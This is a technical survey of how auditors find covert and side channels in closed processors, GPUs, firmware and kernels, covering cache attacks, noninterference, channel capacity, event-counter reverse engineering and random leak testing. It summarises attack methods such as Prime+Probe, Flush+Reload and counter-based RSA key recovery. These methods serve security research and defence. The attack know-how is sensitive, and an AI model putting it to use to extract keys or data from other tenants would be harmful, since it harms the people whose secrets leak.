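# Auditing closed hardware, firmware and kernels for covert information channels

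## What a hidden information channel is and what an outside auditor can see

A hidden information channel is a path by which data leaves a program, a chip or a machine through a mechanism intended for another purpose. For example, one program can slow another down by using the same memory, and the second program can read a message in the delays. Auditors try to find these channels systematically, measure how much data they can carry and, where possible, learn why they exist. The work is hardest on closed systems, meaning processors, firmware and software that a vendor sells or rents out without publishing the design or the source code. Machines that run large AI models usually contain several closed components, and many of these machines serve customers who have no reason to trust one another.

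### Covert channels and side channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to anyone, including the program's owner. Lampson called the task of enforcing this the confinement problem. Unlike a faulty computation, which produces wrong answers, a leak generally leaves no sign.

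Lampson's examples of leaks range from obvious to obscure. The service can write the data into a file in its owner's directory. It can hide a few bits in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It can open and close files so that a second program reads ones and zeros from whether a file is free or locked. It can also alternate between computing and disk access, and a program running at the same time will detect the machine speeding up and slowing down. Lampson called only this last kind of leak "covert". Later writers broadened the term, and a covert channel now means any mechanism not meant for communication that one party can deliberately use to send information.

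A side channel is a path by which a system reveals information without anyone intending it, for example through how long an encryption takes. The same mechanism can often also be used to send information deliberately. In *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) trace the idea of leaking data through a processor's cache to Hu's 1992 work on intentional transmission. Proposals to use it against encryption keys came later.

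Specialists also separate storage channels from timing channels. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for US government evaluators, Gligor (1993) gives an example of a storage channel in Unix, where a directory that still contains files can't be deleted. A program with access to secret data can send one bit by putting a file in a directory or taking it out, and a program without that access can read the bit by trying to delete the directory. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of a shared resource, such as processor time, and the receiver measures how long it has to wait. Gligor concedes that there is no fundamental distinction between the two in theory. In practice, an auditor can spot a storage channel in the values and error messages that a system returns, while detecting a timing channel requires a clock and many repeated measurements.

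### How a shared cache turns activity into delay

A cache is a small, fast memory in which a processor keeps copies of recently used data. On the processors that Tromer and colleagues studied, a read from the innermost cache took about 0.3 nanoseconds, and a read from main memory could stall the program for 50 to 150 nanoseconds. Memory protection stops one program from reading another's data, but the programs compete for the same cache space, so each affects how fast the others run.

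A cache consists of S sets, each with room for W blocks of B bytes. The block at address a can go only into set number ⌊a/B⌋ mod S, so it competes only with other blocks assigned to that set. In the innermost data cache of AMD's Athlon 64, B is 64, S is 512 and W is 2. Blocks that lie 64 × 512 = 32,768 bytes apart therefore go into the same set, which can hold two of them.

Suppose a receiver fills a set by loading two such blocks of its own. To send a 0, the sender does nothing. To send a 1, it loads a block of its own that belongs in that set, which forces the processor to throw out one of the receiver's blocks. The receiver then loads its two blocks again and times them. Two fast loads mean 0, and a slow load means 1. This technique is called Prime+Probe because the receiver primes the set, waits, and then probes it. *RogueRFM* (2025) points out that the sender and receiver don't need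 to share any memory addresses.

The method works just as well on a program that was not written to send anything. Fast implementations of the AES cipher look up values in tables at positions that depend on the secret key, so the cache sets that an encryption touches carry information about the key. Tromer and colleagues recovered the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition after 800 writes to it and 65 milliseconds of measurement.

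Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD* (2014), exploited a different case, where two programs share a page of memory because both use the same library or because the system has merged identical pages to save space. The attacker flushes one line of the shared page from every cache, waits, and times a reload. Here a fast reload means that the victim has read the line in the meantime. On an Intel i5-3470 processor, virtually all loads from the innermost cache took 44 clock cycles and over 98% of loads from memory took 270 to 290, so a threshold of 120 cycles separated the two cleanly. The attack recovered on average 96.7% of the bits of an RSA key from a single signature or decryption, with attacker and victim in separate virtual machines. The machines were otherwise idle, which made recovery easier.

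### Noninterference and channel capacity

A useful definition of "no channel" has to cover mechanisms that nobody has thought of yet. Researchers at SRI, a Californian research institute, developed the standard one, noninterference: what one party observes does not change when another party's secret data changes. Gligor gives the original version by Goguen and Meseguer (1982), which deletes the other party's inputs altogether. For two users X and Y of a machine, X does not interfere with Y if

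Y(w) = Y(w/X)

for every input sequence w that ends with an input from Y. The term w/X stands for the same sequence with all of X's inputs removed, and Y(w) is the output that Y receives at the end. Because w can be of any length, the definition also rules out a leak that the machine stores and releases much later, which a tester who checks only the next response would miss. It rules out timing channels only if the moment at which an output arrives counts as part of the output.

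An auditor who can only run tests can disprove noninterference by finding one reproducible sequence for which the two sides of the formula differ, but cannot prove it, because the formula has to hold for all sequences. Current work on processors mostly uses a relative version, conditional noninterference, which *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) describes as the primary property for stating that microarchitectural side channels are absent. It requires that two runs which look the same in a written model also look the same to an attacker on the more detailed machine. A leakage contract, which is a model of what a processor is expected to reveal, can serve as the written model.

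Few shared machines come close to full noninterference, so the size of a leak matters. The channel capacity is the most information, in bits per second, that a channel can carry reliably given its errors. If a sender transmits R binary symbols a second and noise flips each one, 0 or 1 alike, with probability p, the capacity is

C = R(1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If a channel carries 1,000 symbols a second with 10% errors, H(0.1) is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469, and C is 1,000 × 0.531, or about 531 bits a second. Shannon used a similar example in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to explain why the capacity is well below 900 bits a second, even though 90% of the symbols arrive correctly. The receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and locating the errors takes information too. At 50% errors the capacity is zero, although half the symbols are still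 right by chance.

Shannon also proved that suitable coding can make the error rate as low as desired at any speed below C, so noise slows a channel but doesn't close it. A recollection published by Multicians, a site about the early operating system Multics, describes a demonstration in which a user typed "trojan horse" and a second process typed the same words a little later, with occasional X's where there were bit errors. The demonstration's programmer pointed out that better coding would eliminate the X's.

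Modern cache channels are much faster. *SMaCk* (2025) reports one that uses the instruction cache of x86 processors, made by Intel and AMD, and carries 188.9 thousand bits a second with 0.3% errors. If those errors are symmetric, the formula gives a capacity of roughly 183 thousand bits a second. At that speed a 256-bit encryption key leaks in under two milliseconds, while a terabyte of AI model weights would take more than 16 months. The US guidelines that Gligor discusses set limits at 0.1 and 1 bit a second, but he doubted that fixed limits made sense. At 0.1 bit a second a 64-bit key leaks in under 11 minutes, yet 10,000 bits a second may be tolerable for a large archive of satellite images.

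### The layers of a machine that runs an AI model

A request to an AI model passes through many layers of software and hardware, most of it on or around a GPU, the graphics processor that does the bulk of the arithmetic. From the top down they are:

| Layer | What it does | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Queues requests, runs the model, returns answers | Open-source versions exist, such as vLLM; commercial services often run private ones |
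| Compute kernels | Carry out single steps of the model on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication | Mixed; Nvidia ships major libraries such as cuBLAS without source |
| Compiler | Translates source code into machine instructions | GCC and LLVM are open; the final stage of Nvidia's GPU compiler is closed |
| Driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Often partly open |
| Firmware | Runs on small controllers inside the device | Usually closed, and signed by the vendor |
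| Microcode | Implements a processor's more complex instructions | Closed |
| Chip | Executes the instructions | Manuals for ordinary processors are public; the internal design, or microarchitecture, is mostly secret |

The word "kernel" has two unrelated meanings in this stack. An operating-system kernel is the privileged core that controls memory and devices in a system such as Linux. A compute kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. In 2022, Nvidia published the source of its "open GPU kernel modules", which are driver code for the Linux kernel and contain none of Nvidia's matrix-multiplication libraries.

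Even when one layer of a system is open to inspection, a closed layer can still leak information. *BLACKOUT* (2025) notes that a compiler can introduce side channels into a program whose source has none, and that hardware optimisations, often undocumented, can leak secrets even when the compiled instructions look safe.

### Why classical analysis needed a specification

The older methods for finding covert channels started from a description of the system. The best known is Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983). The analyst makes a column for every operation a program can call and a row for every attribute of a shared resource. A cell gets an R if the operation reads the attribute and an M if it modifies it. The analyst then adds indirect reads, because if an operation modifies one attribute based on another, anyone who reads the first learns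 something about the second. Only attributes whose rows contain both an R and an M can be channels, and the analyst checks each of these for a workable way to send information.

Kemmerer's worked example is a small file system with eight operations. One attribute records which processes have a file open for reading. Opening a file changes this record, and trying to lock the file for writing tests it, because the lock fails if any process has the file open. A process that may only read can send a 1 by opening a file, and a process that may only write receives it when its lock fails. The analysis found two potential storage channels among five candidate attributes.

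The matrix can be no better than the description it is built from. Kemmerer warned that analyzing an English description or a formal specification cannot uncover every channel, and wanted analysts to repeat the exercise on the program code. Gligor reports an example from Secure Xenix, a Unix variant, in which an analysis of three internal variables from the reference manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another, compared with an automated analysis of the source code. The auditor of a closed chip or firmware image is in a worse position than an analyst with those manuals. The vendor may document the columns, which are the instructions and commands a program can issue, but the rows are buffers, predictors and queues whose existence the auditor often has to infer from measurements.

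### Levels of access

An auditor with the least access can only run programs and time them, which is called a black-box audit. This is enough to find leaks, but an auditor who doesn't know the design may miss them. Tromer and colleagues compared their Prime+Probe attack, which relies on a model of the cache, with a contemporary attack by Bernstein, which looks only for statistical patterns in encryption times. In the same set-up, an encrypted Linux partition, Prime+Probe succeeded with 65 milliseconds of measurements, while Bernstein's code found no signal in ten hours.

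Partly open drivers show how software addresses the hardware. Event counters, registers that count internal events such as cache misses, give a partial view inside the chip, but what they leave out can mislead an auditor. *PerSpectron* (2026) describes Flush+Flush, a variant of the cache attack in which the spy times the flush instruction, which takes longer when the data is in the cache. The spy process reads no memory and causes no cache misses, so a detector that monitors its hits and misses records no sign of the attack.

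With source code or the chip design, an auditor can fill in Kemmerer's matrix or attempt a proof of noninterference. This work can be slow, and a manual semantic analysis of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. An automated check of Honeywell's SCOMP left 68 suspicious flows, only 14 of which caused covert channels. The auditor also has to establish that the vendor built the installed program from the source under review.

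Physical inspection means opening the package and imaging or probing the circuits. It can reveal hardware Trojans, which are circuits that somebody deliberately added or altered and that no published design would mention. It is more a different kind of access than a higher level of it, because an auditor with a microscope but no source code still knows little about the serving software.

### Existence, speed and intent

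Auditors of closed systems try to determine whether a channel exists, how fast it is, and whether someone put it there deliberately. Evidence that answers one of these questions rarely answers another. A reproducible timing difference can show that a channel exists, but not how fast it is, because the speed depends on how well the sender uses it. Kemmerer calculated the rates for two programs that signal by holding a processor for varying lengths of time on an ideal, noise-free machine. Sending one bit per turn gave 998 bits a second, eight bits per turn gave 6,369, and sixteen gave only 243. The rate an outside auditor achieves is therefore a lower bound on the channel's speed, and someone who knows the design may do much better.

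Intent is even harder to establish because, as Kemmerer observed, many channels are a necessary part of a system's normal operation. A cache that two customers share for speed leaks in the same way whether or not the vendor intended it to. Catching a channel in use may not help either. Gligor found that an auditor often cannot use logs to distinguish covert signalling from innocent use of the same operations. A sender can also encrypt the data first, so that even a complete recording of the signal looks like noise.

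## Reconstructing an Intel memory unit from its event counters

Processor designers build event counters into chips so that programmers can find out why their software is slow. An auditor can use the same counters to work out unpublished parts of a chip's design. If the auditor's model of the design could not produce the observed counts, and noise does not explain the mismatch, the model is wrong.

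### The function that assigns addresses to cache slices

Intel divides the last-level cache, which all cores of a processor share, into slices. An unpublished function of the memory address determines which slice holds a piece of data. A Prime+Probe attack on this cache needs addresses in the same slice, because addresses in different slices don't compete for space. The attacker can find them by trial and error, but has to repeat the search for every attack, which is slower than calculating them from the function. *Reverse Engineering Intel Last-Level Cache Complex Addressing Using Performance Counters* (Maurice, Le Scouarnec and colleagues, 2015) recovered the function with a documented Intel counter that records lookups in each slice.

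The researchers flushed one address 10,000 times, causing a lookup each time, and then read the counters of all the slices. On a processor with four slices, one address produced 11,620 lookups in slice 0 and fewer than 1,500 in each of the others, so it belonged to slice 0. Repeating this for every address takes about 45 minutes per gigabyte of memory and produces a huge table of addresses and their slices. Reducing such a table to a short formula is very hard in general, and a standard program for the task had produced nothing after 2,000 hours.

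The team got further by noticing patterns in the table that are typical of XOR, an operation (written ⊕) whose result is 1 when an odd number of its input bits are 1. Flipping one input of an XOR always flips the result, so an auditor can test each address bit separately. Take a toy cache with two slices and four address bits, b₃b₂b₁b₀, in which the counters place address 0000 in slice 0. The auditor flips one bit at a time:

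| Address | Bit flipped | Busiest slice | Is the bit in the function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | b₀ | 1 | Yes |
| 0010 | b₁ | 0 | No |
| 0100 | b₂ | 1 | Yes |
| 1000 | b₃ | 1 | Yes |

The slice number is therefore b₀ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃. The auditor can check the formula on an address not used to derive it, such as 1001, which should be in slice 0. The method depends on the function being an XOR. If the chip computed b₀ AND b₁ instead, flipping either bit alone from 0000 would not change the slice number, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither bit matters.

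With four slices, the slice number has two bits, each computed by its own XOR. On a Xeon E5-2609 v2, each XOR combined 17 address bits, and the formulas matched the team's entire table of measurements. Recovering the functions took at most five minutes per processor. Across three generations of Intel designs, the functions depended only on the number of cores. Other researchers had earlier used timing to recover the functions, but they missed the lower address bits because they compared only addresses that collided in the same cache set, which all have the same lower bits.

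Maurice and colleagues then used the function to build a covert channel that carried about 223,000 raw bits per second. Reading the counters requires operating-system privileges, but an attacker who already knows the function doesn't need to read them. The short formula exists only for processors whose number of cores is a power of two. Yarom, Ge and colleagues used a different technique to recover the function of a six-core chip in *Mapping the Intel Last-Level Cache*, and found that knowing it cut the work of profiling the cache for an attack about a thousandfold.

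### Turning a model into inequalities

Few hidden components have a counter that reveals their state so directly. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing a model of a whole component against many counters at once, and applies it to the memory management unit of Haswell, a 2013 Intel processor design.

The memory unit translates the virtual addresses that programs use into physical addresses. It keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). If a translation is missing, the unit does a page-table walk, reading up to four tables in memory, each pointing to the next. A page-directory cache stores partial results so that a walk can skip some of the tables.

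The auditor draws a diagram of all the paths that an operation can take through the unit. An operation here is a micro-op, one of the small steps into which a processor splits an instruction. Each path has a signature, which lists how much it adds to each counter. Let W be the number of page-table walks that loads from memory cause, and M the number of times that loads miss in the page-directory cache. Researchers had generally assumed that the unit consults this cache exactly once per walk, which gives three paths:

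| Path | Added to W | Added to M |
|---|---|---|
| The TLB has the translation | 0 | 0 |
| Walk, with a hit in the page-directory cache | 1 | 0 |
| Walk, with a miss in the page-directory cache | 1 | 1 |

If f₁ operations take the path with a hit and f₂ take the path with a miss, then W = f₁ + f₂ and M = f₂. As f₁ can't be negative, M can't exceed W. In general, a model permits the counter values v that satisfy

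v = Σ f(p) S(p), with f(p) ≥ 0 for every path p,

where S(p) is the signature of path p and f(p) is the number of operations that take it. These values form a cone: multiplying a permitted set of counts by any positive number gives another permitted set. The flat sides of the cone are the inequalities between counters, and the CounterPoint software derives them automatically.

If a program produces W = 100 and M = 120, then f₂ must be 120 and f₁ must be −20, which is impossible. On Haswell, M did exceed W for some programs, so the common assumption was wrong. One repair is to suppose that the unit consults the page-directory cache before it starts a walk and can abandon the request before the walk begins. This adds a path that contributes 0 to W and 1 to M. Twenty operations on the new path and 100 on the original path with a miss would produce the counts in the example. Lindsay and colleagues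 also counted the loads that missed in the TLB and later completed, and found signs of another mechanism, in which several requests for the same page each consult the page-directory cache and then share a single walk.

A model with more paths fits observations more easily. Once the diagram includes the path for abandoned requests, it allows any non-negative values of W and M, so these two counters alone can't refute the model. Lindsay and colleagues therefore used 26 counters together. They added features until a model fitted every observation, then removed features to see which were necessary.

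### Allowing for noise

A modern processor can count thousands of kinds of events, but it typically has only four to eight physical registers to count them in. If an auditor requests more events than there are registers, the software switches the registers between events and estimates each total from the part it counted. This is called multiplexing, and the noise it adds can push a count outside the cone even when the model is right.

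CounterPoint samples the counters at regular intervals and calculates a region that should contain the true counts with 99% confidence:

(v − ȳ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − ȳ) ≤ χ²

Here ȳ is the average of the samples, the matrix Σ describes how uncertain the averages are and how their errors vary together, and χ² is a threshold that depends on the confidence level and the number of counters. The region is an ellipsoid, which the software encloses in a box to simplify the calculation. It then searches for non-negative path counts that give a point of the cone inside the box. If there are none, the auditor rejects the model. Because the box contains the ellipsoid, this shortcut can miss violations that a test against the ellipsoid would catch, but it doesn't report any extra ones.

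Many of the counters rise and fall together, so treating them jointly makes the region much smaller. More than a quarter of the counter pairs had a correlation above 0.9. Using these correlations revealed over 24% more violations than treating each counter's noise as independent.

### What the Haswell measurements showed

Lindsay and colleagues ran four standard benchmark suites and two small programs of their own, using between 250 megabytes and 600 gigabytes of memory. This gave about 20 million counter samples. Their initial model, which followed Intel's documentation and earlier research, implied 31 constraints, and the measurements violated 8 of them. A model with five extra features fitted everything. Removing the features one at a time gives a rough idea of how much evidence there is for each:

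| Model | Observations that do not fit |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 209 |
| All five extra features | 0 |
| Without merged walks | 143 |
| Without early lookup in the page-directory cache | 142 |
| Without walks that make no visible memory access | 56 |
| Without the translation prefetcher | 5 |
| Without a cache for the root level of the page table | 0 |

Strong evidence indicates that when several operations need the same translation, the unit merges their walks into one. For some programs, this cuts the number of walks by nearly half.

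The translation prefetcher fetches translations before a program needs them. The team had far fewer observations of it, because its effects appeared only in a test program that steps through memory in order, but they could still describe it in detail. A 4-kilobyte page holds 64 cache lines. The prefetcher starts when a program moving upwards through a page reads lines 51 and 52 in succession, or one moving downwards reads lines 8 and 7. It appears to respond to loads but not to stores, and it acts before the processor looks in the TLB, whereas researchers had commonly assumed that a TLB miss triggers it. It stops if it reaches a page-table entry the processor has not yet marked as used.

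The root-level cache would hold entries from the topmost of the four tables. Many researchers assume it exists, but some earlier reverse-engineering studies found no sign of it. CounterPoint did not determine whether the cache exists, because models with and without it fit equally well.

Aborted walks are also consistent with all the measurements, and it seems the unit can abandon a walk at any point, even before it has read anything from memory. But they don't explain why some completed walks showed no memory accesses. When Lindsay and colleagues removed completed walks without accesses from their model and relied on aborted walks alone, 37 observations no longer fitted. A model in which the processor abandons a walk and later repeats it did fit, but only if the counters don't include the repeated accesses. The processor may therefore skip the accesses, or it may make them without the counters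 recording them. The authors say a firmer answer would require new counters or Intel's internal design files.

All these conclusions also depend on which mechanisms the auditor thought to include in the diagrams. If every model that fits the counts contains merged walks, then merged walks are very likely real, unless a mechanism nobody included would produce the same counts.

### From a hidden feature to a leak

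None of these features is a proven leak. To prove one, an auditor has to show that a victim's secret changes the feature's state or speed, and that another party can detect the change despite the noise. The Haswell experiments did not include another party. Lindsay and colleagues switched off the setting that lets two programs share a core, because it causes counting errors, and their models do not yet cover multiple cores. The prefetcher is a plausible candidate, since even an abandoned prefetch can change the contents of the cache. The team could not determine whether loads that the processor starts on a wrong guess and later discards can trigger the prefetcher, which would matter for transient-execution attacks.

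Other researchers have exploited similar components. In *Binoculars* (2022), Zhao, Morrison and colleagues found that page-table walks interfere with other memory operations, and that a single instruction can cause a delay of up to 20,000 clock cycles. They built a covert channel that carries 1,116 kilobytes (about 8.9 million bits) a second, and stole signing keys from the OpenSSL encryption library. *New Cross-Core Cache-Agnostic and Prefetcher-based Side-Channels and Covert-Channels* (2023) reverse-engineers a prefetcher that Intel's main architecture manual doesn't mention, then uses it to monitor which memory pages a victim is using.

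*Peek-a-Walk*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, exploits the traces that a walk leaves in the innermost cache. In each of the four tables, the walk uses nine bits of the address to choose an entry, and fetching that entry leaves a trace. If the processor wrongly guesses that a piece of secret data is an address and starts to translate it, the traces depend on the secret. Ordinary walks leave traces too, so the researchers ran each experiment with and without the wrong guess and subtracted one result from the other. To find out which trace came from which table, they arranged memory so that the walk got one table further each time. On an Intel Core i9-13900K they could recover up to 42 bits of a 64-bit secret, provided that its top bits had the pattern of a valid address. Intel referred them to existing protections and updated its public guidance.

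An auditor can also look for unexpected leaks directly, without a model of the component behind them. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2026) does this at the boundaries between programs, using a random-testing tool called Revizor.

### Vague, noisy and undocumented counters

Vendors define many events in only a few words, and the missing memory accesses on Haswell show how much can depend on what a counter leaves out. Adding counters helps only up to a point. In one example from Lindsay and colleagues, a flaw in a model was detectable with three counters but not with two. But each extra counter adds multiplexing noise. Under one of their test constraints, loads that complete after a TLB miss can't outnumber completed walks. Once 19 counters were active, Lindsay and colleagues could no longer tell at 99% confidence whether the measurements violated this constraint.

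Many counters are missing from the manuals. Intel processors select an event with a 16-bit code, which allows 65,536 combinations, but Intel has published only about 200. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration and Exploitation of Hidden PMU Events*, ran thousands of instructions and checked every code for changes. They found 20,599 undocumented codes that responded on a Core i7-6700 and 12,503 on a newer i9-13900K. They believe some of these codes are duplicates. In one group on the i7-6700, every code whose lowest bit was 1 produced counts, which suggests that the chip checks only that bit and that these codes all select the same event. An attacker could use 357 of the hidden codes to read out data in Meltdown, a transient-execution attack. Lindsay and colleagues suggest that their method could help establish what such counters measure, but they have not yet tried this.

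The chip's age also limits the results. Maurice and colleagues were already testing Haswell processors in 2015, and Intel has changed its designs many times since. The method may not be easy to apply to a newer chip, because the inequality between M and W is testable on Haswell thanks to a counter for walks caused by loads, which many other processors lack.

### Why vendors restrict counters

A counter that helps an auditor understand a chip can also help a spy learn what someone else is running on it. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) demonstrated this on vision-language models, which are AI models that take both images and text, running on a user's own computer. Some of these models cut an image into tiles, and the number of tiles depends on the image's shape. On an Intel Core i7-13700, a tall image took about 48 seconds to process and a square one about 110, so a program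 without special access could tell the shape from the time alone.

Cache-miss counts added information about the images' content. Among square images of the same size, random noise caused 16.9 billion misses on average and an imitation X-ray caused 17.9 billion. A simple classifier using both time and cache misses sorted images into four types with 84% accuracy. The test used only synthetic images, so accuracy on real documents may differ. On an AMD processor with a larger cache, the difference in misses disappeared but the difference in time remained. Hadad and Guri recommend restricting access to the counters, which would hide information about an image's content but not its shape.

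They describe the counters as accessible to ordinary programs in default Linux configurations, but Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues write in *CounterSEVeillance* that Linux blocks this access by default. Such a setting gives no protection against whoever controls the machine. Confidential virtual machines are meant for that situation, and encrypt a customer's memory so that even the cloud operator can't read it. Gast and colleagues found that the operator of an AMD machine could still read counters for 228 kinds of events while a customer's confidential virtual machine was running. By interrupting the virtual machine after every instruction and checking three counters, they could see which way each branch in the program went. They recovered a 4,096-bit RSA key from a single signature in less than eight minutes. AMD had treated this kind of monitoring as out of scope, on the grounds that it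 reveals which code is running but not the data. After the disclosure, AMD planned more protection.

Intel hides the activity of confidential machines from the operator's counters. Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues point out in *TEEcorrelate* that, as a result, an attacker can rent a protected machine and attack its neighbours from inside it, and the operator can't use counters to detect the attack. Cloudflare, for example, uses seven counters to detect attacks in one of its services, though that service is not confidential.

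They propose a compromise in which the processor updates the operator's counters only after long stretches of work and lets each value differ from the true count by up to 1,024. They estimate that attacks that took seconds or minutes would then take between one day and more than two years. Auditors who compare totals over long runs would probably lose little, since an error of 1,024 is tiny next to billions of events. They could still detect a difference of a billion cache misses between two images.

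### What restriction costs auditors

Restrictions on somebody else's machine matter less if the auditor can buy the same chip. Maurice and colleagues needed full control of a processor only while recovering the slice function, and the result applied to other processors with the same number of cores. It is a bigger problem when the vendor disables the counters in the configuration the auditor wants to examine.

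According to Nvidia's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the company's drivers have restricted its GPUs' counters to administrators since it responded to a 2018 paper on GPU side channels. An auditor who owns the machine can lift this restriction, but a customer who rents only part of one generally can't. Newer drivers let an administrator grant access to individual users.

In the confidential mode of its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia disables the counters entirely because they could reveal what the device is doing. ACM Queue reports that the hardware of the H100, a Hopper GPU, enforces this. A separate development mode keeps the encryption but makes the counters available. According to Nvidia's release notes for Hopper, a GPU in this mode fails attestation, the check in which a device sends a signed statement of its firmware and settings, so it can't pass for one in production. An auditor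 can therefore study a GPU in development mode and argue that production mode behaves the same way, but can't use counters to confirm this on the configuration that customers verify and rely on. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that the company's profiling tools don't work at all in one confidential set-up that joins several GPUs. An auditor can still time memory accesses without counters, but a slow access doesn't show which component caused the delay.

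## Random testing of AMD and Intel processors for unexpected leaks

Lindsay and colleagues could test their models of Haswell's memory unit only against mechanisms they had thought of. Random testing doesn't require a model of the chip's components. An auditor writes down what a program may reveal, runs millions of random programs on the chip, and looks for any that reveal more. This can uncover leaks in components that nobody outside the vendor knows about, but it doesn't explain the leaks. One such campaign found two serious leaks in AMD processors, and the researchers had to wait for AMD to publish the cause.

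### Transient execution

A modern processor starts new instructions before earlier ones have finished. When it reaches a branch whose condition it can't evaluate yet, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. The discarded work, known as transient execution, has no effect on the program's own results, but any data it loaded stays in the cache.

Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, illustrates the problem with a short program based on the Spectre attack:

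```
if (input < A.size)
    y = A[input]
    z = B[y]
```

The check on the first line should stop the program from reading past the end of array A. But if the processor predicts that an out-of-range input will pass the check, it reads A[input] anyway, and the value there may be secret. It then loads the entry of array B at the position given by that value. When the prediction turns out to be wrong, the processor discards y and z, but the entry from B stays in the cache. An attacker can learn the secret by timing reads from B to find which entry was loaded.

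Meltdown exploits errors rather than wrong guesses about branches. A program tries to read the operating-system kernel's memory, and the processor briefly lets the following instructions use the data before it raises an error. Vendors and software developers have since added many protections, such as instructions that clear internal buffers whenever the kernel returns control to a program. Oleksenko and colleagues point out that several of these protections were incomplete or didn't work at all. Developers usually check protections by confirming that a known attack no longer works, or by reasoning about them on paper.

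### Leakage contracts

Programs routinely leak information through the cache, so auditors use a leakage contract to filter out the expected leaks. The contract assigns each run of a program a contract trace, which lists what each instruction may reveal. A processor satisfies the contract if an attacker can't distinguish any two runs that have the same contract trace and start from the same internal processor state.

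Reineke's example is a simple processor that takes 32 clock cycles for a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor violates a contract under which a division may reveal only the number being divided, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 have the same contract trace but take 1 and 32 cycles. It satisfies a contract that also allows the divisor to leak. But the timing reveals only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, so the processor also satisfies a stronger contract that allows only this fact to leak.

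If vendors published contracts that their chips satisfied, programmers could write safe code without knowing the chips' design. Intel and Arm offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process. But Reineke notes that these guarantees don't rule out timing differences due to speculation, and that nobody has yet worked out how to express the guarantees precisely as contracts. Auditors of commercial processors therefore write their own contracts.

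### How Revizor tests a processor

Revizor is an open-source tool that searches for violations of a contract. Its developers call the method model-based relational testing, because it uses a model of the expected leaks and compares runs with one another. Each round has five steps:

1. Revizor puts together a random program from a pool of permitted instructions.
2. It generates random inputs, which fill the program's memory and registers.
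3. It runs the program on the real processor with each input and records a hardware trace, such as the set of cache lines that the program touched.
4. It runs the program with the same inputs in an emulator, a piece of software that imitates the processor's documented behaviour, and records the contract traces.
5. It looks for two inputs that have the same contract trace but different hardware traces.

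Revizor checks whether two inputs with the same contract trace produce different hardware traces. It never compares a hardware trace directly with a contract trace, so the two don't have to look alike. A simple emulator that doesn't model the chip's caches, buffers or predictors is therefore enough to test a complicated processor.

*Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023), an earlier paper from the Revizor project, contrasts this approach with tools that vary code known to trigger a leak. Such tools can find variants of known leaks but are poor at finding new kinds. Osiris, another automated tool, measures timing differences in random snippets of code. Oleksenko and colleagues say the leaks it finds could affect other programs, but that it doesn't explicitly test for this.

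### A definition of isolation

Earlier versions of Revizor ran each test entirely inside the operating-system kernel. Oleksenko and colleagues extended it to look for leaks between parties that the hardware is supposed to keep apart, such as two virtual machines, or the kernel and an ordinary program.

Let p be the program, including the instructions of both attacker and victim. Let a be the attacker's data, v the victim's data and μ the processor's internal state at the start. The processor isolates the victim if, for every p, a and μ, and for any two sets of victim data v₁ and v₂,

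Contract(p, v₁) = Contract(p, v₂) implies Measure(p, a, v₁, μ) = Measure(p, a, v₂, μ),

where Measure is what the attacker observes. This is noninterference with an exception for whatever the contract allows. In the campaign, the contract let the victim reveal which memory addresses it read and wrote, and where its jumps and calls led. Common operating systems don't hide these facts. Linux, for example, doesn't clear the caches when its kernel returns control to a program. The contract did not allow the victim's data to leak.

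In the researchers' example, the victim reads a number from the memory address held in a register called rax, adds 1 and writes the result back. Suppose Revizor tries three inputs:

| Input | Address in rax | Number stored there | Contract trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0xa | 5 | Enter at 0x10, load 0xa, store 0xa, leave to 0x20 |
| 2 | 0xb | 5 | Enter at 0x10, load 0xb, store 0xb, leave to 0x20 |
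| 3 | 0xb | 9 | Enter at 0x10, load 0xb, store 0xb, leave to 0x20 |

Inputs 1 and 2 have different contract traces because the victim uses different addresses. The attacker may well be able to distinguish them, but Revizor ignores the difference. Inputs 2 and 3 have the same contract trace and differ only in the number stored at 0xb. If the attacker's measurements differ between these two, the number has leaked, and Revizor reports a violation. This can happen on processors vulnerable to microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a family of leaks in which an attacker's instructions transiently receive data from internal buffers. Here, that data might be the number the victim has just written.

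Random instructions would almost never switch correctly from one virtual machine to another. The user therefore writes a template with the steps for switching, and Revizor fills the gaps with random code, for example 64 instructions each for the attacker and the victim. To check for leaks between virtual machines, the test runs the attacker's machine, then the victim's, then the attacker's again to take the measurements.

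Linux's built-in system for managing virtual machines was too slow for the random tests, and its safeguards would have blocked some of the invalid settings that provoke leaks. So the team wrote more than 3,500 lines of code that take over the processor core, turn off interrupts, clear the caches, run the test and restore the original state.

### Coping with undocumented microcode

Entering or leaving a virtual machine triggers a large amount of microcode, which adds noise to the measurements. The researchers couldn't remove this noise because they didn't know exactly what the microcode does. Even two runs with identical inputs could produce different hardware traces, so simply comparing traces raised many false alarms.

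They solved this by repeating each run and comparing how often each trace appeared, using Pearson's chi-squared test. Let n₁(t) and n₂(t) be the number of times that trace t appears with each of two inputs. If the inputs make no difference, both counts should be close to their average, E(t). For each input, Revizor calculates

χ² = Σ (n(t) − E(t))² / E(t),

summing over all the traces, and then averages the two results. If the average is below a chosen threshold, it treats the inputs as indistinguishable.

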